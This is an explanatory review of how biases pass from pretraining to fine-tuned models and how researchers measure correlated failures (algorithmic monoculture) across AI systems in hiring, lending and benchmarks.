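If all the CVs in an employer's training data are in standard English, *x*₂ is always 0 and *w*₂ stays at −2 however long the training lasts. The penalty then takes effect when the employer runs the model on less formal text, such as interview transcripts. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) gives the general form of this argument. In a real network, many features share the same parameters, so training on standard English could still shift the penalty by accident.

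They then showed that biases survive fine-tuning in image classifiers. A model pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, relied on round yellow shapes to recognise tennis balls. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, a smaller collection with no tennis balls, it remained sensitive to yellow circles that the researchers pasted onto the pictures, while a model trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 was not sensitive to them. In another experiment, they planted a bias by adding a yellow square to some photographs of dogs in the pretraining data, then tried to remove the bias by adding the square to random pictures in the fine-tuning data. This worked when every layer of the network could change, but not when they retrained only the last one.

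Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, were more optimistic. They pretrained one model to tell men from women and three control models to recognise other things, such as hats. They then fine-tuned each on 1,024 photographs of celebrities to detect one of 11 attributes, and compared how often it wrongly detected the attribute in women and in men. The model pretrained on gender was more biased than the controls for four attributes, including earrings and bags under the eyes, but not for the other seven. More data closed the gap, at about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes. The pretrained bias was more likely to survive if the attribute was correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data or was harder to see than gender. Changing the mix of men and women with an attribute could also cut the bias substantially with little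 loss of accuracy.

Wang and Russakovsky think the two studies disagree because they retrained every layer, while some of the earlier experiments had frozen all but the last. That explains only part of the difference. Salman and colleagues also found that a bias survived when they retrained every layer of a model that had learned to associate men's faces with age and women's with youth. Their fine-tuning data contained only women, so nothing in it contradicted the association between men and age. The number of parameters that can change matters, but the data must also include examples that contradict the association. With enough such examples, retraining only the last layer may help. Wang and Russakovsky cite Kirichenko and colleagues, who had some success doing this with about 130,000 photographs.

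Evidence from language models is just as mixed. Earlier studies that Wang and Russakovsky cite found that fine-tuning data affected bias more than pretraining data did, which is hard to reconcile with the cross-tuning result. The kind of fine-tuning may explain some of the disagreement, because training on one narrow task could overwrite more of what that task uses than general instruction training does.

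Kondapally and colleagues tried to train dialect bias out of LLaMA-3.1-8B by teaching it to give each tweet in African American English the score it had given the standard English version. They used LoRA, a common, low-compute method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. When the model rated tweets singly, the gap between dialects narrowed for about half of the 12 traits and widened for others, including aggression and rudeness. When it compared tweets side by side, the gap narrowed for four traits and widened for eight. This training targeted the bias directly and used matched pairs of tweets, two advantages that a deployer's ordinary fine-tuning would usually lack. But the dataset was small, and the researchers did not report whether retraining every parameter would have worked better on the same model.

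An institution's past records are often poorly suited to removing a bias, because they tend to include few members of an excluded group and may label those few unfairly. Hirevue's interview scoring uses versions of RoBERTa, one of the models in which Hofmann and colleagues found dialect prejudice. Hirevue trained on 1.5 million transcripts, far more than the number of examples in any of these fine-tuning experiments. That much data could remove the prejudice, but only if the transcripts include many speakers of the dialect and the labels treat them fairly.

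Many deployers do no fine-tuning and only write instructions for a model that a developer has already post-trained. Instructions can reduce bias without changing the model. The best wording that Huijzer and Chen tried narrowed the gap between the most and least favoured groups by 27% on average.

### Biases that post-training adds or reverses

Not every bias in a post-trained model is inherited, and some run opposite to historical discrimination. In Huijzer and Chen's tests, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o favoured women and African Americans, especially when the request explicitly stated the person's sex and background. They also favoured younger people, a more familiar prejudice. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten models before and after post-training and found that post-training shifted eight of them against older job applicants, although the models tended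 to prefer Black and female applicants.

These preferences do not cancel out the stereotypes described above. A model might approve more loans for people who state that they are African American and still rate a speaker of African American English as less intelligent. The same model could therefore help or harm a Black applicant depending on how the application reveals race, whether through a statement, a name or a way of writing.

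Post-training can also weaken an inherited bias. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the models without post-training favoured the speaker's own group and disparaged others, but only some of the post-trained ones did.

A model can even form a bias about groups that appear nowhere in its training data. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), language models assigned tasks to members of invented groups that did not differ in ability. The models came to reserve particular tasks for particular groups, and their assignments were less fair than those of human participants. They could not have learned these specific biases from historical records, though pretraining may have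 given them a general tendency to sort people by group.

An experimenter can separate an inherited bias from a new one by changing one stage of training and holding the rest fixed.

| Comparison | Result that points to inheritance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The same model before and after fine-tuning | The bias is there beforehand | A pretrained model can score near zero and still set the direction of a later bias |
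| A fine-tuned model and one trained from scratch on the same data | Only the fine-tuned model has the bias | Few deployers have enough text to train a usable language model from scratch |
| Two pretrained models with their fine-tuning datasets swapped | The bias follows the pretrained model | The models may differ in design as well as data |
| One model design pretrained on original and on altered data | The bias changes with the pretraining data | Very expensive for large language models |

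Each comparison needs several training runs, because Itzhak and colleagues found that some biases were near zero with one random seed and much higher with another. Only the last comparison can show that particular historical material caused a bias. Researchers have made that comparison with small image models, but for the dialect prejudice in large language models, the main evidence of a historical origin is still its resemblance to stereotypes from the 1930s.

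A bias can be widespread among a model's deployers whatever its source. For example, if a developer's post-training makes a model less favourable to older applicants, every employer that uses the post-trained version starts with that bias, even if no past employer's records contributed to it.

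## How correlated failure is defined and measured

Deployers that inherit the same bias can still refuse different people if they set different thresholds or add their own information. To find out whether failures coincide, researchers follow the same people across systems and compare the number who fail everywhere with the number expected by chance. Choosing this baseline is harder than counting the failures, and some estimates of monoculture almost disappear when the baseline changes.

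### The table of failures

The data form a table with a row for each person and a column for each system. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) calls this table the failure matrix. A cell contains 1 if the system failed the person and 0 if it did not. In this invented example, three employers each refuse two of five applicants.

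| Applicant | Employer A | Employer B | Employer C | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carla | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dev | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ewa | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each column shows one employer's failure rate, here 40%, and each row shows one person's results across the whole market. An auditor who inspects employers one at a time sees only the columns, and would miss that all three employers refused Ana. If employer C had refused Ben instead of Ana, all three failure rates would still be 40%, but everyone would have passed somewhere.

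Researchers have to define what counts as a failure. Where there is a right answer, such as whether a biopsy found cancer, a failure is an error. Hiring often has no agreed right answer, so Bommasani and colleagues suggested in 2022 that researchers might count rejections instead, though this count does not show which rejections were justified.

Filling in the table requires the systems' outputs but not their code. Someone also has to link each person's records across organisations, which privacy rules can make difficult or impossible.

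### Observed and expected systemic failure

The systemic failure rate is the share of rows that contain only 1s. It tends to be higher when the systems are less accurate or more selective, even if they have no particular tendency to fail the same people. To remove that effect, Bommasani and colleagues divided it by the independence baseline. For *k* systems with failure rates *f*₁ to *f*ₖ:

baseline = *f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₖ

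homogenisation ratio = systemic failure rate ÷ baseline

This ratio is their measure of outcome homogenisation for individuals. It is 1 if failures coincide as often as independence predicts, above 1 if they coincide more often, and 0 if nobody fails at every organisation. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues explain the rate predicted by independence as how often three firms would all refuse if each assessed a different applicant, chosen at random.

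If 1,000 people apply to three employers that each refuse half of them, the baseline for three refusals is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%, or 125 people. If 200 people are refused by all three, the ratio is 200 ÷ 125 = 1.6. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because if the decisions were independent, the number would fall between about 104 and 146 in 95% of cases. The five-person table has a higher ratio, 20% ÷ 6.4% = 3.1, but that figure depends entirely on one person, Ana. Small counts also make results less reliable in real studies. Bommasani and colleagues found that trends in systemic failure could be unstable even in tightly controlled experiments.

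Real applicants rarely all apply to the same employers, so the researcher multiplies the failure rates of the systems each person faced, then averages the products across people. If half of the 1,000 people had applied to two of the employers and half to all three, the baseline would be the average of 25% and 12.5%, which is 18.75%, or about 188 people.

Ratios are hard to compare between settings with different failure rates. Three systems that always fail the same people, at a rate *f*, have a ratio of *f* ÷ *f*³, or 1 ÷ *f*². That is 4 if each system fails half the people and 100 if each fails 10%. Toups and colleagues report that three commercial AI systems had error rates of 1.5%, 1.5% and 4.3% on one speech dataset. If their failures were independent, all three would fail on about one recording in 100,000. They failed together on about two in 1,000, a ratio of roughly 200. On a dataset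 of faces, where error rates were between 28% and 39%, the ratio was only about 4. Yet all three systems failed on 15% of the faces, which is 11 percentage points more than expected, compared with an excess of 0.2 points for speech.

The two ways of measuring an excess can even give opposite trends within one dataset. In a set of pictures of facial expressions, Toups and colleagues compared pictures on which human annotators agreed with pictures on which they did not. The difference between observed and expected systemic failure grew with disagreement, but the ratio was highest where disagreement was low. For someone concerned with how many people a market shuts out, the difference is usually more informative. (With two systems, this difference is the covariance of their failures, and dividing it by the product of their standard deviations gives the ordinary correlation coefficient.)

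### Groups instead of individuals

A researcher who cannot link individuals can still compare groups. The group version of the ratio replaces each person's record with the failure rates for that person's group *g*:

group ratio = sum over groups of [weight of *g* × *f*₁(*g*) × … × *f*ₖ(*g*)] ÷ baseline

Bommasani and colleagues let the researcher weight groups by size, weight them equally, or put all the weight on whichever group fares worst. The last option prevents an average from hiding a small group's exclusion.

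The individual and group ratios can differ widely. In an example from the same paper, Alice and Angelique form one group, and Bob and Bernardo form another. If one model fails Alice and Bob and the other fails Angelique and Bernardo, nobody fails twice and the individual ratio is 0. If both models fail Alice and Bob, the individual ratio is 2. The group ratio is 1 in both cases because each model fails half of each group. The group ratio detects coinciding failures only when they fall more heavily on some groups than others, so it would miss a shared model that arbitrarily rejected the same few members of every group.

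### The whole distribution of refusals

Systemic failure is one end of a distribution that also includes people with no refusals, one refusal and so on. Under independence, these numbers follow the Poisson-binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads from several coins that each have their own bias. To find the chance of exactly one refusal from three employers, take each employer in turn, multiply its refusal rate by the other two employers' acceptance rates, and add the three products. With refusal rates of 20%, 50% and 60%:

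(0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4) + (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4) + (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.44

The same method gives 16% for no refusals, 34% for two and 6% for three.

Comparing the whole distribution with this baseline can reveal patterns that the ratio does not show. The table uses the earlier example of three employers that each refuse half of 1,000 people. In the second row, a shared model decides 200 of the cases for all three employers, accepting half and refusing half, and the employers decide the rest independently. In the third row, the employers share a blacklist of 135 people and judge everyone else independently.

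| Arrangement | No refusals | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent decisions | 125 | 375 | 375 | 125 |
| A shared model for 200 cases | 200 | 300 | 300 | 200 |
| A shared blacklist of 135 people | 167 | 366 | 267 | 200 |

The ratio is 1.6 for both the shared model and the blacklist. But the shared model makes acceptances coincide as well as refusals, so it produces equal excesses of people accepted everywhere and people refused everywhere, while the blacklist produces most of its excess among people with three refusals. Toups and colleagues found excesses of both kinds in commercial systems.

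A chi-squared test can check whether the gaps between observed and expected counts are larger than chance would produce. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues used one on their hiring data. In a dataset with millions of applications, the test can also detect gaps too small to matter, so researchers also need to look at the size of the excess.

### When people differ

Employers can produce a ratio above 1 without sharing a model, data or vendor. Suppose the three employers share none of these, but each refuses 70% of one half of the applicants and 30% of the other half, choosing independently within each half. Each employer still refuses 50% of applicants overall, so the baseline is still 12.5%. But all three refuse 34.3% (0.7³) of the first half and 2.7% (0.3³) of the second. The average is 18.5%, and the ratio is 1.48. Out of 1,000 applicants, 185 get no refusals, 315 get one, 315 get two and 185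 get three, which looks much like the result of a shared model.

The two halves may differ in a way that matters for the work, perhaps because one half lacks a required qualification. Or all three employers may share a prejudice, for example against a dialect that one half speaks. The ratio is 1.48 in both cases, so it cannot distinguish between them. The researcher can calculate a group ratio only if someone recorded the trait that divides the halves. The group ratio here is also 1.48, so the difference between the halves accounts for the whole excess, but this does not show whether the employers had a good reason to treat them differently.

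Software engineers encountered this problem decades ago. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program in the hope that their versions will fail on different inputs, so that a majority vote gives the right answer. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) built a model of why this hope might fail. At its centre is a function they called the intensity of coincident errors, which describes how prone programmers are to introduce faults that make their versions fail together. The same reasoning works for people. Let θ be a person's chance of refusal, and suppose it is the same at two employers that otherwise decide independently. Then:

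share refused by both = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if everyone has the same chance of refusal, so any difference between people raises the ratio above 1. In the example with two halves, θ is 0.7 or 0.3 and its variance is 0.04. Two employers would both refuse 29% of people instead of 25%, a ratio of 1.16. Adding the third employer raises the ratio to 1.48.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes John Knight and Nancy Leveson's 1986 experiment with real programs, in which 24 versions failed at least once. Those versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and later analysis traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of fault.

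Differences between people can also lower the ratio if systems disagree about which candidates are weak. Suppose one employer refuses 70% of the first half and 30% of the second, and another does the reverse. Only 21% of people then get two refusals, against a baseline of 25%. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* similarly shows that programming teams with diverse methods are less likely to produce versions that fail together. A ratio near 1 therefore does not rule out a shared component, since opposing preferences elsewhere in the employers' procedures could offset its effect.

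Toups and colleagues tried a baseline that allows for difficulty by assuming that a share α of items is hard for every system and the rest are easy. A system with an overall failure rate *f* then fails on a fraction (1 + Δ)*f* of the hard items and a correspondingly smaller fraction of the easy ones. The example above is the case where α = 0.5 and Δ = 0.4. To match the commercial systems' results, they typically had to assume that about a quarter of the items were around 3.5 times as hard as average, an assumption they considered quite extreme.

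They nevertheless kept plain independence as their main baseline, arguing that difficulty depends on who is judging. A picture that three AI systems get wrong may be easy for a person, and the systems may fail on it because their training data has the same gaps. Disagreement among human annotators predicted some of the shared failures on facial expressions, but the systems failed together more than expected even on pictures that annotators found clear. This is a good reason not to assume that difficulty is unrelated to what the systems share, but a weaker reason to leave difficulty out of the baseline, because the excess of shared failures then reflects both differences between items and anything the systems have in common.

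Bommasani, Bana and colleagues defend the independence baseline by noting that it predicted total rejection well in the correspondence audit of 108 US companies. However, the economists who ran that audit designed their invented résumés to be equally appealing, so employers had few differences between applicants to agree on. Real applicants vary much more in experience and skill, so even unconnected employers could easily produce a ratio above 1, and the audit does not show how far above.

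### Shared wrong answers and residuals

Studies of language models often use exam questions instead of applicants. Two accurate models will agree on most questions because both are right, so *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked only at questions that both models got wrong and measured how often they chose the same wrong answer. If models picked at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question, they would agree a third of the time. On HELM, a leaderboard from Stanford, pairs of models agreed about 60% of the time. On a leaderboard from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, most questions had ten options, so random choice would give only 12.7% agreement, but pairs agreed 42% of the time.

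Using random choice as the baseline makes it easy to find correlation, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. Suppose 75% of the models that miss a question independently choose the same wrong option, and the rest split evenly between the other two. Two wrong models would then agree 0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125² = 59% of the time, almost exactly the figure for HELM. Such tempting options do exist. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But models might find an option tempting because they trained on the same misleading text, which is the kind of dependence the measure is meant to detect.

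In 2025, Shashwat Goel and colleagues proposed a measure that counts agreement on right answers too. It subtracts the agreement that the models' accuracies alone would produce. Two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would be expected to agree on about 65% of them (0.8 × 0.8 for shared right answers plus 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3 for shared wrong ones). Like the random-choice baseline, this calculation treats all questions as equally hard.

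When models give ratings, researchers may not be able to count how often the models choose the same wrong option. Kim and colleagues had 20 language models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions, subtracted a human's rating of the same match, and measured how strongly the differences, called residuals, were correlated between models. A weakness of this method is that mistakes in the human ratings also create correlation. If the human rated a strong CV too low, every competent model would have a positive residual for it, even if the models had nothing in common.

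A residual is the difference between what happened and what a null model predicted, so the correlation between two employers' residuals depends on the null model as well as on their decisions. Suppose several employers consider the same applicants, and each independently refuses 70% of one half and 30% of the other. If the null model gives every applicant a 50% chance of refusal, the residuals of any two employers have a correlation of 0.16. If it gives applicants in the first half a 70% chance and those in the second half a 30% chance, the correlation for the same decisions is 0.

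### The objection from the choice of null model

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that any measurement of monoculture must depend on the analyst's choices in this way. Nikhil Garg also worked on the study of correlated errors, so the criticism comes from within the field. They reanalysed the answers of 72 models to 14,042 questions on HELM, and of 451 models to 11,994 harder questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard.

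Their null model came from item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse exams:

probability that model *j* answers question *i* correctly = Φ(*a*ᵢ*θ*ⱼ + *d*ᵢ)

Here *θ*ⱼ is the model's ability, *d*ᵢ is higher for easier questions, and *a*ᵢ reflects how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ turns the sum into a probability. The researchers fitted this formula once with *d* fixed at zero for every question and once with a separate *d* for each question.

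When the null model ignored item difficulty, the AI models appeared slightly more correlated than under the baselines of Kim and colleagues and of Goel and colleagues. Accounting for difficulty shrank the correlations substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. The main analysis counted each answer option as a separate item, so that the null model could also allow for how tempting each wrong option was. Treating each question as one item gave similar results.

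Estimates of excess correlation also depend on which models the analysis includes, so it may be too quick to conclude that earlier studies mistook hard questions for monoculture. In a second experiment, Jo and colleagues trained 57 models on US census data to predict whether a person earned over $50,000. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees, 15 were neural networks and two were logistic regressions. The researchers kept the null model with difficulty and changed only which models they included. When they analysed the random forests alone, they found almost no excess correlation, although all forty had the same basic design. The estimated correlation among the same random forests rose as they added the other models, and then 25 artificial ones that succeeded at random. Similarly, OpenAI's models on HELM did not look correlated until the analysis included other companies'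 models.

This is because the null model estimates difficulty only from the models' answers. If forty similar models all predict someone's income wrongly, the fitted formula treats that person as a hard case. The shared mistake becomes visible only when models unlike those forty predict the income correctly. The low correlations on HELM could therefore mean either that its models fail independently once difficulty is accounted for, or that they are so alike that the formula counts their shared faults as difficulty, and the researchers could not determine which.

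They also proved that, for any pattern of failures, some null model can account for it. The proof gives each person a hidden type that lists what every system will decide about them. With three employers there are eight types, from people whom nobody refuses to people whom everybody refuses. Once we know someone's type, one employer's decision gives us no new information about the others, so the decisions count as independent, even if all three employers run the same model. Suppes and Mario Zanotti proved a related result in 1981, that variables have a common cause that makes them conditionally independent if and only if they have a joint probability distribution (Suppes 1988, *Probabilistic causality in space and time*).

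The hidden types explain nothing, because they only restate the results. But less extreme null models can have a similar effect. As Jo and colleagues allowed for more kinds of ability, up to 64, the remaining correlations on both leaderboards fell towards zero.

This objection seriously weakens any claim that a single number measures monoculture, but it does much less to show that shared exclusion is rare. An exam question can be hard in the ordinary sense, but an applicant's "difficulty", if inferred from refusals, is just employers' tendency to refuse that applicant. Suppose every model marks down speakers of African American English, a prejudice that Hofmann and colleagues found in several models. A null model fitted to the refusals would classify those speakers as difficult applicants, and the measured correlation would then exclude the shared prejudice. Toups and colleagues also point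 out that systemic failure has the same consequences whether or not difficulty caused it. In the example with two halves, 185 people have no offers whatever null model the analyst uses. The cause does matter when choosing a remedy, because replacing a shared model would not help someone whom every employer would refuse anyway.

Jo and colleagues advise evaluators to start with a diverse and representative set of models and questions, and to choose plausible null models on theoretical grounds instead of by how well they fit. This means deciding which sources of agreement a null model should account for. In hiring, it might account for agreement due to a required licence but not agreement due to dialect. Evaluators should then repeat the analysis with each plausible null model and investigate any differences in the results.

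Jo and colleagues followed this advice on their own data by allowing for two kinds of ability. On HELM, both kinds largely tracked overall accuracy, which left the question open. On Hugging Face, the models formed two clusters that did not match their accuracy or their strengths in different subjects. The clusters seemed to follow the models' origins, such as the contributor or model family. They concluded that some monoculture exists there, because a null model that included these clusters would treat the effect of common origin as part of the baseline. This evidence is more persuasive than a correlation alone, but it relies on interpreting plots rather than on a formal test of origin.

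Researchers can avoid much of the problem by running an experiment in which the same people face two sets of systems with equal failure rates, and the systems in only one set share a component. Differences between the people affect both sets, so a higher systemic failure rate in the set with the shared component is evidence that sharing it made failures coincide.

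## Whether sharing data or a model makes failures coincide

Bommasani and colleagues ran experiments of this kind in 2022 to test what they called the component-sharing hypothesis, that deployers will fail the same people more often if their systems share components, such as training data or a foundation model. The hypothesis predicts that a market will shut out more people than it would if the deployers used equally accurate systems with fewer components in common, but it does not predict how many.

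### Training on the same records

The first experiment needed datasets that allow several predictions about the same person. Bommasani and colleagues used three and trained a separate model for each prediction:

- 1,000 German credit contracts: whether the loan was a good or bad risk, and whether the amount exceeded 2,000
- US census records of 3.6 million people: whether a person had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance
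- records of 21,790 US law students: whether they passed the bar exam, and whether their grades were above average

A person counted as a systemic failure if every model was wrong about them. For each dataset, the researchers compared models trained on the same sample of people with models trained on separate, non-overlapping samples of the same size. They tried four types of simple model and averaged the results of 25 training runs at each sample size.

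Models that shared a sample generally failed the same people more often than models with separate samples did, in all three datasets and with all four types of model. Error rates were almost the same, so anyone who checked only accuracy would have missed this difference. In some runs, however, the models with separate samples failed together just as often or more. On the census data, the difference was clearest when the samples were small.

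Chance gaps in a sample probably explain much of this. A small sample of borrowers might include almost no self-employed people, and then every model trained on it will make poor predictions about them. Separate samples have different chance gaps. But all the samples came from the same dataset, so a group missing from that dataset would be missing from every sample, shared or separate. The experiment therefore shows what happens when models share particular records, but provides little evidence about employers whose separate records all leave out the same kind of person.

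In the census data, sharing also affected individuals much more than racial groups. The group ratio stayed near 1 while the individual ratio rose above it, so an audit by race would have missed most of the shared failures.

### Building on the same foundation model

Bommasani and colleagues did not expect the result of their second experiment. They trained models in three ways to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Some models started from random parameters and were trained only on the celebrity photographs. Others started from CLIP, an OpenAI model pretrained on a much larger collection of images and text from the web. The researchers either adjusted all of CLIP's parameters (full fine-tuning) or left them unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its representations (linear probing). All the models had the same network design.

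The models trained from scratch, which had no foundation model in common, produced the most shared failures. Linear probing, which leaves all of CLIP's parameters in place, came second, and full fine-tuning came last. If sharing a model makes failures coincide, linear probing should have produced the most shared failures, followed by full fine-tuning and then training from scratch.

Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the models trained from scratch all picked up the peculiarities of their only training data, a single collection of celebrity photographs, and that this mattered more than sharing parameters. The models built on CLIP had also learned from the web, which may have kept them from relying on those peculiarities. This explanation is plausible but untested. One test would be to train the from-scratch models on separate halves of the collection and see whether they shared fewer failures.

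If the explanation is right, giving up a common foundation model would not necessarily make employers' mistakes more independent. Firms that each built a small model from the same narrow set of industry records might reject the same people more often than firms that adapted one broad model. But the evidence comes from two easy tasks with little social importance. The researchers also tried eyeglasses and neckties, but dropped them because the models made so few mistakes that nobody was misjudged on all four items.

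For language, they adapted RoBERTa to four collections of text, including film reviews and news articles. The texts had no authors or subjects in common, so the researchers could compare only groups of texts: those that referred more to women, those that referred more to men, and the rest. Linear probing again produced the most homogeneous results. They also tried BitFit, which changes fewer than 0.1% of the parameters and so should have behaved much like linear probing if the number of shared parameters mattered most. Its results were about as homogeneous as those of full fine-tuning. The experiments included no language models trained from scratch for comparison.

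Organisations that customise a shared model only by writing a prompt do not change its parameters. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks with four versions of the prompt, and found that rewording the prompt made a single model's predictions somewhat more varied. Two employers that give the same model different instructions will therefore not always reach the same decision.

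### Commercial systems

Small experiments can isolate a cause but do not show how often real products fail together. Toups and colleagues measured this in 11 datasets, with three commercial systems for each task. The table compares the share of items all three systems got wrong with the share expected if they had failed independently.

| Task | Datasets | Error rate of the best system | Expected to fail all three | Failed all three |
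|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising emotions in faces | 4 | 15.6–28.3% | 1.6–3.8% | 6.6–18.1% |
| Recognising spoken commands | 3 | 1.5–21.7% | 0.001–2.7% | 0.2–12.9% |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | 4 | 4.3–13.6% | 0.1–1.4% | 2.1–6.5% |

In many of the datasets, the systemic failure rate was roughly half the best system's error rate, so when the best system failed, switching to the other two would have helped only about half the time.

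Competition between vendors did little to fix these shared failures. Toups and colleagues had data on the same systems from 2020, 2021 and 2022, and looked at every case where a system's accuracy rose by at least half a percentage point in a year. Both rivals also failed on 27% of the items the improving system had got wrong before, but on only 10% of the items it corrected. In one dataset, Amazon's system for judging text corrected 78 items that both rivals got wrong but made new errors on 78 others that both rivals already got wrong, so the number of items that all three systems failed did not fall.

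When a vendor improves its system, the people who benefit most may thus be those its competitors already serve well. But this pattern does not show that the systems had shared components, because items that are hard for any system would also be the last to improve. Toups and colleagues wanted to test whether shared components explained their results but could not, because the companies disclose too little about how they build their products.

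Their study of skin images compared the diagnoses of two AI models and two dermatologists on 656 photographs of skin lesions, each with a biopsy result. On the darkest skin, the two models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than they would if their failures were independent. On the lightest skin, they failed together 1.5 points less often. Both models might have been trained on too few examples of dark skin, but the study did not examine their training data, and Ceccon and colleagues found little effect when they removed such examples in their own test.

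The dermatologists' errors coincided more than the models' did, though by a similar amount for every skin tone. Two doctors who share no software can still make the same mistakes, perhaps because they had similar training or because some lesions are deceptive. The difficulty of the images seems to explain much of the overlap. The two models failed together about as often as independence predicts on images that both dermatologists got right, but more often than that on images that both got wrong.

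### Language models from different developers

Kim and colleagues had more information about what their models shared. Besides the 20 models that rated CVs, they compared 349 on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 on HELM. The average rate of agreement on wrong answers was 42% on Hugging Face and 60% on HELM. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than random choice would predict, so a few near-copies do not explain the averages.

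The researchers then used regression to estimate which features of a pair of models were associated with more agreement. In the table, the first two columns of results show the change, in percentage points, in how often two models gave the same wrong answer. The last column shows the change in the correlation between their errors in rating CVs. That correlation was about 0.65 for a typical pair from different developers. The bottom row adds up the regression's separate terms for accuracy.

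| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM | CV ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 | +2.2 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Same architecture | +7.6 | Not available | Not available |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.6 | +0.09 |

On HELM, which includes the large commercial models, how much models' failures coincided depended far more on their accuracy than on whether they had the same developer. The failures of rival companies' models might therefore coincide more as the models improve, even if the companies have no connection to each other.

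The effect of accuracy may have a less worrying explanation. A strong model misses few easy questions, so most of its errors are on questions with a tempting wrong answer, which other strong models will tend to choose too. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, and Jo and colleagues found that the excess agreement shrank when they allowed for the difficulty of the questions. Difficulty does not so easily explain why two models from one developer agree more than two equally accurate models from different developers, because both pairs answer the same questions.

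### A simulated labour market

Kim and colleagues also used the CV ratings to simulate hiring, with 60 real CVs, 30 real job descriptions and 1,500 randomly generated markets. Firms ranked applicants with the same language model, different models from one developer, the latest model from each of five developers, or models picked at random. For comparison, some firms ranked applicants at random.

In the first test, every firm was filling the same job and interviewed its top quarter of applicants. Firms with the same model all interview the same quarter, so 75% of applicants get no interview anywhere. If 20 firms each ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When the 20 firms used different models, about 20% got none. Using different models thus gave interviews to most of the people whom a single model would have excluded, but still excluded many more than independent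 decisions would have. Restricting firms to one developer's models, or to the latest models, made exclusion somewhat more common than choosing models at random did, but these differences were small compared with the effect of giving every firm the same model.

The 20% does not measure wrongful exclusion, because some candidates were poor matches for the job. The CVs came in equal numbers from three fields (general IT, web development, and consulting or finance), and some of the consultants would have been poor candidates for a web development job by anyone's standards.

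In the second test, each person could fill only one job. Thirty firms had one vacancy each, and each of the 60 applicants ranked the firms in their own order of preference. Every firm filled its vacancy, so 30 people were left without a job whichever models the firms used. Sharing a model could change only who was hired and where.

Applicants who found work did better when all the firms used the same model, because a favoured applicant received many offers and could take the one they liked best. When rankings varied more, people more often ended up at firms lower on their lists. Firms did worse when they all used the same model. In a smaller market where people had rated each applicant's fit by hand, the strongest applicants were less likely to be hired if every firm used the same model than if firms used different ones. Firms did best with the latest models, even though these agreed with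 each other more than a random selection of models did, because their greater accuracy outweighed the benefit of more variety.

A shared model also reduced the benefit of applying widely. Someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to be hired as someone who sent one when firms ranked people at random, but only about twice as likely when all the firms used the same model. This helps people who lack the time or money for a long search, but a person the model ranks low gains little by persisting.

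### Whether another vendor's model buys independence

The evidence supports a causal claim for only some kinds of sharing. Deployers that run the same model with the same settings on the same information will get the same results, unless the model's output is partly random, and no experiment is needed to show this. Bommasani and colleagues showed that sharing training records makes failures coincide in small models by assigning the records themselves and keeping everything else the same. They also found that how deployers adapt a foundation model affects how much their failures coincide, and that firms sharing a foundation model do not always fail together more than firms that don't.

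The evidence that a shared developer or architecture makes failures coincide is only correlational. Two models from one company may have similar data and training methods and the same engineers, and a regression cannot easily separate the effects of each. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) warns that comparisons across existing model families are open to confounding and selection bias, and depend on strong, untestable assumptions. The evidence for overlap in pretraining text is weaker still. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* lists it first among possible reasons why models from rival companies make similar errors, but none of the studies described here tested this by training large language models on separate parts of the web.

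Studies of computer programs give the most direct evidence of what a deployer gains by choosing its vendor, which it can do even if nobody knows why models agree. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 language models write programs for 224 problems. For each problem, they took a majority vote among three or five programs on every test. If the programs failed independently, voting would remove many of their errors. Groups of three programs from different models achieved 43% of that gain, and groups of five achieved 44%. Groups from a single model achieved less than 30%. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the style of prompt.

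Some tests are harder than others, which lowers both figures, so neither measures only what the models share. The difference between them is more informative because both kinds of group faced the same problems. Changing models clearly helped, but most of the benefit expected from independent failures was still missing. Nogueira and colleagues inspected the code and found that even programs that failed different tests often contained the same fault. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* describes a similar result for 48 programs written by AI agents, which had 429 coincident failures when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Programs written by different agents and in different languages shared some of the same faults.

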